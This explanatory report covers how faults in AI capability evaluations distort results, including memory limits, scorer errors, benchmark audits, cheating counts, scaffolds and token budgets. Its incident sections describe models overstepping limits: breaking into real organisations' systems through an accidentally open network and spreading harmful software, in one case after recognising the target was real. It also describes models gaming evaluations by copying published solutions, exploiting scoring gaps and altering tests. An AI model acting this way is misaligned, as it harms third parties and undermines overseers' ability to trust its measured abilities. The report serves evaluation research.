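Raising the memory limit to three times the recommended figure prevented most of the crashes but hardly changed the score, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Above that level, the success rate rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6 points, because the extra memory let the model solve tasks in ways that a smaller container could not support. On one statistical task, some models begin by installing a large set of data-science libraries and, under a tight limit, run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit. A tight limit therefore favours code that uses little memory, which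 may not be what the evaluator wanted to measure.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. Anthropic ran each of 227 problems ten times and found that five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. The effect had the same direction across its own models, but Anthropic did not rigorously test other companies' models. Its staff also noticed that scores varied with the time of day, perhaps because servers respond more slowly when busy, but did not measure this.

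These differences are similar in size to ordinary variation between runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found that single-run scores on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they selected, with the set-up unchanged. Repeating the tasks averages out this random variation, but it does not remove the effect of a memory limit that shifts every repeat in the same direction.

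Anthropic recommends that benchmark authors specify both the resources reserved for each task and the limit above which the task is shut down. The two should be close enough that scores at each differ by no more than noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, this allowed a limit of three times the recommended resources. Developers should document and control resource settings as carefully as prompts, and public evaluations should run on several days and at several times of day. Until this is standard practice, Anthropic thinks readers should be sceptical of leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the configurations are documented and match.

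This is good advice for comparing products, where all should face the same limits and a ceiling prevents inflated scores. A test meant to rule out a dangerous capability needs to be more generous, since an attacker who runs out of memory can rent a larger computer. The developer therefore has good reason to also run the tasks without a tight limit and base its conclusion on the higher score. A six-point difference will not matter if a model is far below the threshold, but it could decide the result near it. The study used ordinary coding tasks, so the effect on dangerous-capability tests could be larger or smaller.

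### What run logs reveal

Someone has to read the transcripts to distinguish these faults from real inability. Anthropic defines a transcript as the complete record of an attempt, including the model's outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. A pass rate counts only whether each attempt succeeded. Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators need the full transcript because the same failure can come from a lack of skill, a crashed browser, a refusal or a deliberate attempt to score badly. A success can come from a copied answer or involve dangerous actions along the way.

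Their method has four steps. The evaluator first decides which question the analysis should answer, then confirms that the logs contain everything needed to answer it, such as the model's full instructions. Next, the evaluator writes a rubric for identifying the relevant behaviour and checks the resulting labels against human judgement. Finally, the evaluator compares how often the behaviour occurs in failed and successful runs, and claims that it caused the failures only if an experiment supports this.

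They applied the method to 13 models on τ-Bench Airline, in which a model acts as a customer service agent for an airline. They looked for tasks that almost no model solved and tasks that stronger models failed relatively more often, then checked these by hand. Half of the 50 tasks were faulty. Eight had database or grading errors, such as a flight whose date differed between two records. In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the airline policy the model had to follow, and another eight had ambiguous instructions. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average estimated rate at which a model solves the same task five times out of five from 20.8% to 40.0%. Both rates amount to about 10 tasks, first out of 50 and then out of 25, so the models would almost never have solved a faulty task five times out of five.

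Evaluators can also detect overstated scores by analyzing logs. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $1,000 testing models with a scaffold from the official τ-Bench repository. Log analysis then showed that the scaffold's worked examples included tasks from the test, so they discarded the results.

More caution is needed with the statement by Kirgis and colleagues that tool-use errors account for "upwards of 50%" of failed tasks in many evaluations. They cite two studies. The first, *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), had GPT-5 read the last 20 turns of each failed attempt and choose one cause. Tool-use errors made up about 70% of GPT-5's own failures (380 of 541), but the share for the other five models ranged from about 5% to 42%. The category covers agents that used their tools incorrectly, which is a weakness in the agent rather than a fault in the environment.

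The other cited study, by Kapoor and colleagues, separates tool failures from environmental barriers such as crashed browsers, unavailable files and packages that would not install. It used GPT-5 to label 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Tool failures in failed runs | Tool failures in successful runs | Barriers in failed runs | Barriers in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
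| AssistantBench (web research) | 32.1% | 24.5% | 56.4% | 2.3% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 97.7% | 100% | 43.8% | 28.0% |
| CORE-Bench (reproducing published research) | 89.7% | 83.9% | 40.3% | 10.6% |

Tool failures were almost as common in successful runs as in failed ones, and on SciCode they were slightly more common in successful runs, so most of them cannot explain why a run failed. The barriers are better evidence of faults in the environment. The CORE-Bench comparison is more informative than the striking AssistantBench figures, because the AssistantBench rubric counted a barrier only when the run ended without a final answer, and such a run could hardly have succeeded.

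Even there, nobody knows how many of the blocked runs would have succeeded without the barrier. To find out, Kapoor and colleagues would have had to replay each run from the point of failure with the error corrected, which they could not afford. The number may not be large, since most of the crashed attempts in Anthropic's memory experiment would have failed anyway.

Models also make mistakes when they read logs. Human reviewers judged 25 of the 50 tasks in τ-Bench Airline to be faulty. GPT-5 flagged 23 of those, along with 12 tasks the reviewers considered sound. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 24 of the faulty tasks and 9 sound ones. Kirgis and colleagues respond that looking for a specific behaviour in a log is much easier than completing the task. That is plausible, and the high detection rate supports it, but a person still has to confirm what the model finds. People do not always agree on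 what counts as a fault either. A separate manual review by Amazon agreed with the one by Kirgis and colleagues on only 41 of the 50 tasks.

### The open network in Irregular's evaluations

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed a fault in hacking exercises run with Irregular, an outside company that builds and helps run such tests (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In each exercise the model had to find a secret string on another machine in a fictional network. According to the prompt, the model was in a simulation and had no internet access. In fact, the machines had internet access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither noticed for months.

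Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found that models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. These three incidents occurred in six runs, the earliest from April. The most serious took place over four runs, in an exercise whose fictional company had the same name as a real website. The model obtained credentials and gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another incident, a model published harmful software, which ran on 15 real systems.

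Anthropic began the review on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's models had exploited a previously unknown software vulnerability to get out, while Anthropic's used a connection that was already open. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day and identified the three incidents the next day. The two affected organisations it managed to contact had not noticed anything.

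Anthropic considers the incidents closer to a "harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the models' alignment. This explains how the models reached real systems and why they first took those systems for part of the exercise. The explanation is less convincing for Claude Opus 4.7, which eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real but did not stop. Claude Mythos 5 suspected it was on the real internet but wrongly concluded it was still in a simulation. Only the newest of the three, an internal research model, stopped once it realised its target was real.

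Anthropic lists several measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely:

- Checking every route to the internet before an evaluation begins.
- Monitoring the evaluation logs in real time.
- Reviewing transcripts and network logs more thoroughly, at both companies.
- Telling the model accurately whether it has internet access and which systems it may attack.

Testing network isolation probably takes the least work of these measures. A short program inside the container can try to contact an outside address, and the harness can refuse to start the evaluation if the attempt succeeds. Better prompts also help, but only if the model follows them. Anthropic also promised more rigorous assurance work with its suppliers.

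The first review missed an incident. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained access to outside systems in January, the month before the model's release, and that Anthropic discovered this only in August. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* explains that the first review relied on an AI-driven search that left out some transcripts. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and reported finding the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. It has also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

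The fault could also have distorted scores. In some runs, the model turned to the internet after it had trouble reaching its intended target, and such a run can fail for reasons unrelated to the model's skill. A model with internet access can also find published solutions, as Kirgis and colleagues note has happened on Cybench. Anthropic's July account does not include corrected scores.

### Similar faults in tests of OpenAI models

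The same misconfiguration affected another developer. OpenAI's *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (4 August 2026) says that Irregular had reported an incident from exercises of the same kind. As before, the prompts ruled out internet access but the machines had it, and the name of a fictional target matched a real domain. The model gained access to the real website. A fault at a shared supplier can affect results from two AI developers, so those results may not be independent evidence.

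OpenAI also describes a case at the UK AI Security Institute. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, as a real attacker would. In its prompt, it named the networks that the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not explain how they could use the open internet. The institute identified 19 events in which models went beyond the intended boundary. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another company's models. In one of the two, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another company's agent had left in public view, so material from one run affected another.

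Irregular's environment did not meet its isolation requirement, which a simple connection test would have exposed. The institute's network worked as intended, but the instructions lacked a necessary rule, so the same test would have found nothing wrong. Monitoring made a large difference to the outcome. The institute's evaluation began on 25 July, security staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, and they contained the activity within about an hour. By contrast, the fault at Irregular had allowed incidents since January.

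### Harm that tool classification does not foresee

Safety standards classify a verification tool by the errors it could miss, which leaves out harm that occurs during the test. If a coverage analyser for aircraft software misreports a branch of code, nobody is harmed until the aircraft flies, so a later check can still catch the mistake. The open network in Irregular's exercises caused harm before any release decision, so no later check could have prevented it. The same harm would have occurred even if every score had been correct and the models had never been released.

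Qualifying the harness only as a verification tool might not have helped. A developer that needed the harness only to measure hacking ability could leave isolation out of the operational requirements required by DO-330, and the harness could then pass every qualification test with its network open. Isolation is more a safeguard than a part of the measurement, and it needs its own requirements and tests.

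An evaluation harness needs two classifications, one for what a wrong score could lead to and one for what the model could do if containment failed. The two can differ widely for the same test. A written test of bioweapons knowledge, given to a model with no tools, may decide whether the model is released but needs little containment. A routine hacking exercise may have no effect on the release decision but still need strict isolation, especially when the developer has switched off the model's usual safeguards to measure its full ability.

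## Faults in scoring

A scorer can mark an attempt wrongly even when the environment works properly. It may reject correct work, which is the dangerous error when an evaluation is used to rule out a capability, or it may credit incorrect work. False credit also matters, partly because it can hide false rejections.

### Kinds of scorer and their usual errors

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* divides scorers into code, models and people. Code is fast, cheap and reproducible, but it often marks valid answers wrong when they do not fit the expected pattern. A model judge handles open-ended work better, but it may score the same answer differently from one run to the next. Human experts provide the standard for calibrating model judges, but they are slow and expensive. The table lists five kinds of scorer in all because code-based scorers work in several ways.

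| Scorer | Rejects valid work when | Credits a failure when |
|---|---|---|
| Text match | The answer is right but uses different words or rounding | The model guesses, or lists every possible answer |
| Unit tests | A test depends on a detail missing from the instructions | The tests leave out part of the task |
| State check | A correct solution ends in a state the author did not foresee | The expected state is trivial, or the same as the starting state |
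| Model judge | The solution is unusual | The answer is fluent but wrong, or even empty |
| Human expert | The expert misreads the work or applies a stricter standard than colleagues | The expert overlooks a mistake |

Text matching is easy to get wrong. A scorer that searches a reply for the word "vulnerable" will also find it in "the server is not vulnerable". *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) recommends checking for such negation. It also cites a finding that unstated assumptions about answer format lowered measured performance by 5.3%.

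A unit test is a short program that runs part of the submitted code and compares the result with the correct one. A state check examines what the model left behind, such as the contents of a database. Anthropic generally prefers to grade the result rather than the steps, because agents regularly find valid approaches that nobody anticipated. Even then, the scorer can define success too narrowly. In one flight-booking task, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better outcome than the expected one, so the scorer recorded a failure.

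Model judges have less obvious weaknesses. Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, cite research in which these judges preferred longer and more polished answers even when they contained factual errors. This would be a serious problem in a test of laboratory protocols, where one wrong step can make a fluent answer useless. Gilda and Gilda also argue that evaluators should treat the result as self-assessment when the judge and the tested model belong to the same family, because the two share training data and blind spots.

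### How scoring errors change a result

Let *p* be the share of attempts in which the model really succeeds, *f* the share of valid solutions that the scorer rejects, and *g* the share of failures that it credits. The scorer then gives deserved credit to *p*(1 − *f*) of all attempts and undeserved credit to (1 − *p*)*g*:

measured rate = *p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*g*

Suppose a developer has set a threshold at a 50% success rate, and the model's true success rate is 55%. If the scorer rejects 15% of valid solutions and never credits a failure, the measured rate is 0.55 × 0.85 = 46.75%, which is below the threshold. With this scorer, any model with a true rate between 50% and about 58.8% would also measure below 50%. Running more attempts would not correct the error.

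False rejection matters most for strong models, and false credit matters most for weak ones. If the scorer rejects 15% of valid solutions and credits no failures, even a perfect model can score only 85%, and a threshold set at 90% will never trigger. If the scorer rejects 15% of valid solutions but also credits 5% of failures, a model that succeeds in only 5% of attempts will score 9%, and more than half of that score will be false credit.

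The two errors can also cancel out. In the 55% example, a scorer that also credited about 18% of failures would produce a measured rate of 55%, even though it marked one attempt in six wrongly. If the developer then corrected only the false credit, the score would fall to 46.75%, below the threshold. A review that removes undeserved credit therefore also needs to look for correct solutions that were rejected.

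In practice *f* and *g* depend on how a particular model solves the tasks as well as on the scorer. For example, METR found several tasks in its own test suite where the instructions were to reach a stated score, but the scorer gave credit only for exceeding it. According to Anthropic, this penalised models such as Claude that followed the instructions, while models that ignored the stated goal received better scores. The fault therefore changed the ranking of the models as well as their scores.

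### CORE-Bench before and after regrading

In CORE-Bench Hard, an agent receives the code and data from a published paper, installs the necessary software, runs the code and answers questions about the output. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 42% of the 45 tasks in its original evaluation on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard.

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, then ran the same model with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding scaffold, and reported several grading errors to the benchmark's maintainers. They spent three days checking his results before publishing *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The official leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, gives the scores to one or two decimal places:

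| Configuration | Score | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent, the maintainers' scaffold | 42.2% | |
| Claude Code, original grading | 77.8% | 35.6 points |
| Claude Code, after manual regrading | 95.5% | 17.7 points |

On these figures, the new scaffold accounts for two thirds of the gain and the regrading for one third. Anthropic's brief account of the episode mentions the grading faults first and the scaffold last, so readers could easily think that bad grading explained most of the difference.

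Grading still had a large effect. The maintainers marked eight tasks as correct by hand and removed a ninth, which depended on a dataset that was no longer online. Only two of the remaining 44 tasks were real failures. The original scorer had therefore rejected between a sixth and a fifth of the agent's valid solutions, slightly worse than the 15% in the example above.

The main cause was the way the maintainers set the scorer's tolerance for numerical answers. When they built the benchmark, they ran each paper's code three times and calculated a 95% prediction interval from the results, so that the scorer would accept small differences due to rounding or chance. If all three runs gave exactly the same result, the interval had no width, and the scorer rejected tiny numerical differences. In an example from Anthropic, an answer of 96.12 failed because the expected value was 96.124991 followed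 by further digits. In other tasks, the instructions allowed more than one reasonable interpretation, but the scorer accepted only one.

These faults went unnoticed because the best agents scored only about 20% when the benchmark was new, and few of them got far enough to submit a correct answer in an unexpected form. This is a problem for any threshold evaluation, because a scorer that works well on today's models may start rejecting valid work just as a model nears the threshold. A researcher at the model's developer, which had a commercial interest in a higher score, eventually found the errors.

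*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a longer study, has since cast doubt on how much of the gain came from the scaffold. The researchers examined the logs of the strongest agents and found 15 tasks with errors, including wrong reference answers and tasks that no agent could solve. They also found 20 tasks in which an agent could take a shortcut, such as reading the answer from a results file left with the code. They corrected or removed the affected tasks and added ten new ones, for a total of 39.

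On the corrected benchmark, Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with CORE-Agent and 89.7% with Claude Code, a difference of only three tasks. Comparison with the earlier results is inexact because the tasks have changed and the two runs used different reasoning settings. But CORE-Agent's score nearly doubled, which suggests that faulty tasks had lowered it far more than the first round of regrading could reveal, since the maintainers had regraded only the run with Claude Code.

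### OpenAI's audits of the SWE-bench tests

The SWE-bench benchmarks use unit tests to score models. Each task comes from the history of a real software project and consists of a reported problem and the code from before someone fixed it. The model writes a fix without seeing the tests, and it succeeds only if all of them pass. OpenAI has used these benchmarks to track coding ability under its Preparedness Framework, so their faults can affect safety decisions as well as marketing.

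SWE-bench Verified was itself an attempt to remove bad tasks. OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems from the original benchmark and kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on a second review, which concentrated on 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six software engineers examined each one, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems:

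- In 35.5%, the tests enforced a particular way of writing the fix. One test imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used any other name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. For example, the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once, but the description given to the model covered only one of them, while the tests checked all three.
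- The remaining 5.1% had various other faults.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a later audit of SWE-bench Pro, the intended replacement. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks, and flagged 286. OpenAI then had each flagged task reviewed twice. In one review, AI agents examined it several times, running tests and inspecting the code, and a researcher made the final judgement. In the other, five software engineers assessed it.

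The percentages from the two audits are not directly comparable, because OpenAI expressed the first as a share of the problems it reviewed and the second as a share of the whole public set:

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the set | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks reviewed | 138 that o3 often failed | 286 that the filter flagged |
| Tasks judged faulty | 82 | 200 (agents and researcher), 249 (engineers) |
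| Share of reviewed tasks | **59.4%** | 70%, 87% |
| Share of the whole set | 16.4% | **27.4%, 34.1%** |

The figures in bold are the ones OpenAI reported, and the other percentages are calculated from its counts. For SWE-bench Verified, 59.4% is not the failure rate of the whole benchmark, and 16.4% is not a full estimate because OpenAI did not examine the other 362 problems in this audit. Since o3 could reliably pass those problems, they are unlikely to contain impossible tests, but they could well contain tests that are too easy. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which agents passed 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks without a correct fix.

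OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro is broken lies between the results of its two reviews. It could be too low if the filter missed faulty tasks among the 445 that nobody reviewed further. It would also be wrong to use the whole 30% as *f* in the formula, because it combines faults that fail correct solutions with faults that pass incorrect ones. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the main fault engineers most often gave was incomplete tests, which let a partial fix pass. The corresponding figure for the agents was 4.1%.

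Leading models' scores on SWE-bench Pro, which rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, support this. If no model could pass a broken task, the highest possible score would be about 70%. The best model must therefore have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, either because their tests were lenient, it guessed what the tests required, or it had seen the published fix.

OpenAI found clear evidence that models had already seen some of SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorised the parameter from the software's release notes. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce parts of some original fixes or task descriptions. A model can therefore pass an unfair test through memorisation, so two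 equally skilled models may get different scores because one has seen more of the answers.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February 2026 on the basis of a contamination check, then withdrew the recommendation because of the audit of the benchmark's tests. Ordinary software testing would have missed most of the faults, because the test code ran as written. It had been written to check one programmer's fix, not every possible fix. In DO-330's terms, such a scorer could pass verification but fail validation, because its requirements did not match the task it was replacing.

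Evaluators can find many unfair tests by looking for tasks that no model solves. Anthropic says that a task is usually broken if a frontier model fails it in all of 100 attempts. This rule is less useful for dangerous capabilities, where complete failure may be the true result. A reference solution, a worked answer that should pass every check, can show that success is possible. A persistent limit on scores does not always indicate a fault either. Gilda and Gilda suspected their own software when scores on one task stopped at 90.5% of the best known result, but the limit came from a component that the model kept choosing.

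### Failures that receive credit

The clearest example of false credit also comes from Gilda and Gilda, who built a harness of about 3,700 lines to compare AI agents on machine-learning research. Its Python and Go parts interpreted the same field differently. A default value in one part replaced the verdict that the other had calculated, so the harness recorded every script failure as a success.

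Unit tests, integration tests (which check whether the parts work together) and inspection of the output all failed to reveal the mistake. Gilda and Gilda found it only by examining the database in detail. Running a deliberately broken script would probably have exposed it, if someone had traced the result to the final record. Their paper describes a single system, so it cannot show how common such bugs are, and it does not say how much the bug changed any score. The same mistake in reverse would record successes as failures and make the model look incapable.

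Sometimes the scorer gives credit when there is nothing to score. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that an empty submission received full marks in WildClawBench, a benchmark of long computer tasks, because the scorer did not confirm that a valid file existed. A proper check lowered the score from 1 to 0. The agent had failed the task without trying to deceive anyone, so searching transcripts for suspicious behaviour would not find this kind of error.

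Zhu and colleagues looked for similar weaknesses more systematically. They drew up the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten widely used benchmarks for AI agents. The checklist separates two conditions. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability in question, and outcome validity means that a positive score really indicates success. Seven of the ten benchmarks failed on task validity, seven failed on outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results. Zhu and colleagues measured several of the effects:

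| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing counts as success on tasks that are meant to be impossible | 38% for an agent that does nothing |
| SWE-Lancer | Agents can alter the tests that score them | Up to 100% without solving any task |
| KernelBench | Tests vary the numbers but not the shape or memory layout of the data | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Loose text matching and a model judge of unknown accuracy | 1.4 to 5.2% too high |
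| OSWorld, browser tasks | The scorer depends on websites that have since changed | 28 points too low |

On τ-bench, an agent that does nothing scored 38%, higher than an agent based on GPT-4o, a capable model at the time. An agent that does nothing has no ability, so *p* is 0 and the measured rate equals *g*. Running such an agent takes almost no compute and gives a direct estimate of how much credit the scorer awards for no work.

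Not all of these numbers describe errors in published scores. The SWE-Lancer figure is what an agent could obtain by tampering, not what any leading model had obtained. In τ-bench, a competent agent that recognises and refuses an impossible request deserves the credit, so its score may contain much less than 38 points of error. The OSWorld figure may be near the maximum. Changes to websites had broken 13 of the 46 browser tasks (28%), so a loss of 28 points would mean that the agent could have completed nearly all of the broken tasks.

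Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to improve CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in web applications. In one type of attack, the attacker makes the database pause and infers information from the delay. The scorer only checked whether the pause command appeared in the log, so an agent could pass even if the command never ran. This raised measured performance by 32.5 points. A second fault gave agents an unintended way to reach a server used to confirm that an attack had worked, and closing it reduced success rates by a further 10%. The reviewers discovered this fault because agents, implausibly, passed that check every time.

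Most of the errors on this list made agents look more capable than they were. Such errors cause unnecessary caution and make a benchmark less useful. If an agent with no ability can score 38%, a developer has to set the threshold above 38%, and the remaining range gives less information about models near the threshold.

### Successes that break the rules

In other cases the model reaches the required result in a way the evaluator did not intend. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, searched its past evaluations for such cases, and Hamin and Edelman reported its findings in November 2025. They distinguish between finding an existing solution to a task and exploiting a gap in the scoring.

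| Benchmark | Runs that succeeded because the model found the solution | Runs that succeeded by exploiting the scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 0.3% | |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's internal version | | 4.8% |

These rates are minimums, because the search that produced them can miss cases. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* explains that the centre searched the transcripts with language models because there were too many for people to read. The known effect on Cybench and SWE-bench Verified is too small to matter for most decisions, but on CVE-Bench it could decide the result for a model near a threshold.

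Scores can overstate what an agent did much more often when the answers are easy to find. Frontier Science, one of the 15 benchmarks audited by Shao and colleagues, poses research questions based on published papers. The auditors found overstated scores in 331 of 494 successful runs (67%), usually because the agent had found the source paper and copied the solution. On tasks where they could compare scores with and without access to the source, the difference was 0.447 on a scale from 0 to 1.

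This audit also relied on a model, GPT-5.5, to judge the runs of two models, one of which was GPT-5.5 itself. Checked against 53 human labels, it identified 29 of 38 copied solutions and wrongly flagged two of 12 genuine ones, so it probably missed more cases than it falsely reported. The 67% rate was not typical. Apart from one small benchmark with 36 runs, every other set had a rate of 21.7% or less, and five had no cases at all.

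When a model achieves the outcome by an unintended method, whether it has failed depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. In CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, some models took down the target server by a generic method when the task was to exploit a particular weakness. A real attacker might be satisfied with that outcome, but it is weak evidence of whether the model can exploit the weakness. CAISI's solution, described in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, was to tell models explicitly that causing the outcome in any other way counts as a failure.

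CAISI also found that some of its old rules were too strict. It had prohibited models from looking up any additional information about a weakness, although human researchers routinely download and study the program's source code. The new rule allows this but still forbids looking up a finished exploit. If evaluators had enforced the old wording, they would have rejected legitimate solutions, and the score would have understated what an attacker could do with the model.

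How evaluators score cheating can greatly change METR's estimate of a model's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task that the model can complete half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR first estimated about 13 hours for GPT-5.4. According to OpenAI, human reviewers then found that some successes came from exploiting the task or its scoring, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours after METR stopped counting them. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating.

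The model and its attempts were the same in each case, and only the counting rule changed. The range is so large partly because METR fits a statistical curve to the results, so a few long tasks can strongly influence the estimate. But the counting rule can also change an ordinary success rate. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, of which 40 succeed without cheating, 20 succeed by cheating and 40 fail. The success rate is 40% if the evaluator counts the cheating runs as failures, 50% if it leaves them out and 60% if it counts them as successes. With a threshold at 50%, the rule determines whether the model crosses it.

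A run in which the model cheated can be counted as a failure, left out, or counted as a success, and there is a reasonable argument for each. The model did not do the task, so counting the run as a failure avoids crediting it with an ability it has not shown. But the model might have succeeded honestly without the shortcut, in which case a failure understates its ability. Leaving the run out avoids judging it either way, but distorts the result if models cheat mainly on the hardest tasks, because the remaining tasks are then easier than the original set. Counting the run as a success gives too much credit for the intended skill, although finding an unexpected way around an obstacle may itself be relevant to a hacking evaluation.

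OpenAI recommends that evaluators report which successes they disqualified, why, and how much the estimate depends on it. For a rule-out, the developer should also calculate the result under every plausible counting rule. If even the highest figure is below the threshold, the choice of rule does not affect the decision. If the figures fall on both sides of the threshold, the developer can close the loophole and rerun the affected tasks to see whether the model can solve them without it.

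## Elicitation settings and how far they move the result

A correct scorer can only record what the model achieved under the conditions of the test. Suppose a developer gives a model 2 million tokens to break into a simulated company network, and the model runs out halfway through. The harness recorded the failure correctly, but an attacker could keep buying tokens until the same model finished the job, so it would be wrong to conclude from this test that the model can't break into the network.

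An elicitation setting has no correct value that a reviewer could look up. Evaluators can find out how much a setting matters by changing it and keeping everything else the same, and they have now done this for several settings that developers use in threshold evaluations.

### Scaffold and tools

Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 included a task in which the model had to speed up a kernel, a small program that does heavy arithmetic for machine learning. Anthropic reports that the same model reached a best speedup of 190 times with its standard scaffold and 427 times with an experimental one. It estimates that a human expert would need about 8 hours to reach 200 times and about 40 hours to reach 300 times. Changing the scaffold therefore moved the model's result from just below the 8-hour level to above the 40-hour level.

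The choice of scaffold did not change the formal result, because the model's average speedup exceeded the threshold of only 100 times. If the threshold had been 200 times, the choice of scaffold would have decided the result. Anthropic's account of the task doesn't explain what the experimental scaffold did, so outsiders cannot tell which feature caused the difference.

Other benchmarks show similar differences. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro with a standardised scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code. On CORE-Bench, switching to Claude Code had an even larger effect before the maintainers corrected the tasks. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a forecasting study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with more.

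Public comparisons often change several things at once, but *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a small test that changed only the scaffold. The researchers ran three models on 15 retail tasks from τ-bench, always with the same simulated customer. GPT-4o's success rate was 0.267 higher with its best scaffold than with its worst, a difference of 4 tasks. This estimate is rough because it is based on one run per task. All three models did worst with ReAct, a simple loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting.

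An unsuitable scaffold may lower a model's score without leaving an error in the log. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, tested Kimi K2.7 on ClawMark, a benchmark of simulated work that continues over several days. With the Codex CLI scaffold, every run ended normally and produced a result the scorer could read, but the average score was 12 out of 100. With OpenCode, 12% of runs did not finish cleanly, yet the average score was 70. An evaluator who checked only for crashes would have preferred Codex CLI and greatly underestimated the model's ability.

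More tools do not always help either. Zhang, Xu and colleagues mention a case at the software company Vercel, where an agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100% after engineers cut its tools from 15 to 2. In another case, adding a search agent raised scores on SWE-bench Pro by about 2 points. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) tested a common way of saving space, making the model search for a tool before using it. With the model, control loop and tools unchanged, hiding the tools could increase token use or lower accuracy. A developer therefore cannot assume that a long list of tools amounts to strong elicitation.

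### Context management

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and a long hacking attempt can exceed that limit. A scaffold with compaction replaces the older part of the record with a summary so the model can continue. Without compaction, the attempt may stop, or the model may lose track of a password or an open connection it found earlier. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better on its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for hacking tests, when the scaffold used compaction. The model and the ranges were the same, so a test without compaction would have understated what the model could do.

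Compaction is often one of several context-management features in a scaffold. Suppose a model scores 60% on a set of long puzzles with a standard scaffold and 95% with one that adds compaction and other such features. The lower score is fairer for comparing the model with others that used the standard scaffold, but the higher score better shows what the model can do. The 35-point difference would not measure the effect of compaction alone.

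### Token budget

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the effect of token budgets in the most detail. Its paper *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on two cyber ranges, a corporate network that takes 32 steps to compromise and an industrial control system that takes 7. Each tenfold increase in the token budget added roughly the same amount of progress. OpenAI, citing AISI's cyber range evaluation, says that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and that performance was still rising at the highest budget tested.

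The upper end of these curves is less certain than the lower end. In one set of results for the corporate range, AISI ran several models 15 times with up to 10 million tokens but only 5 times with up to 100 million.

Shorter tasks can need large token budgets too. In its suite of narrow hacking tasks, AISI found that models solved about 8% only after using at least 10 million tokens, and some took up to 50 million. With a smaller budget, those tasks would have looked impossible for the models. If difficult tasks take longest, these may also be the tasks that matter most for a rule-out.

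*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to seven benchmarks and up to 12 models. In the main experiment, six models attempted five benchmarks with the same scaffold and prompts, and with matched budgets of 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt, ten to a thousand times the usual limits. The scaffold summarised old material when the record passed 130,000 tokens, and the models could submit repeatedly.

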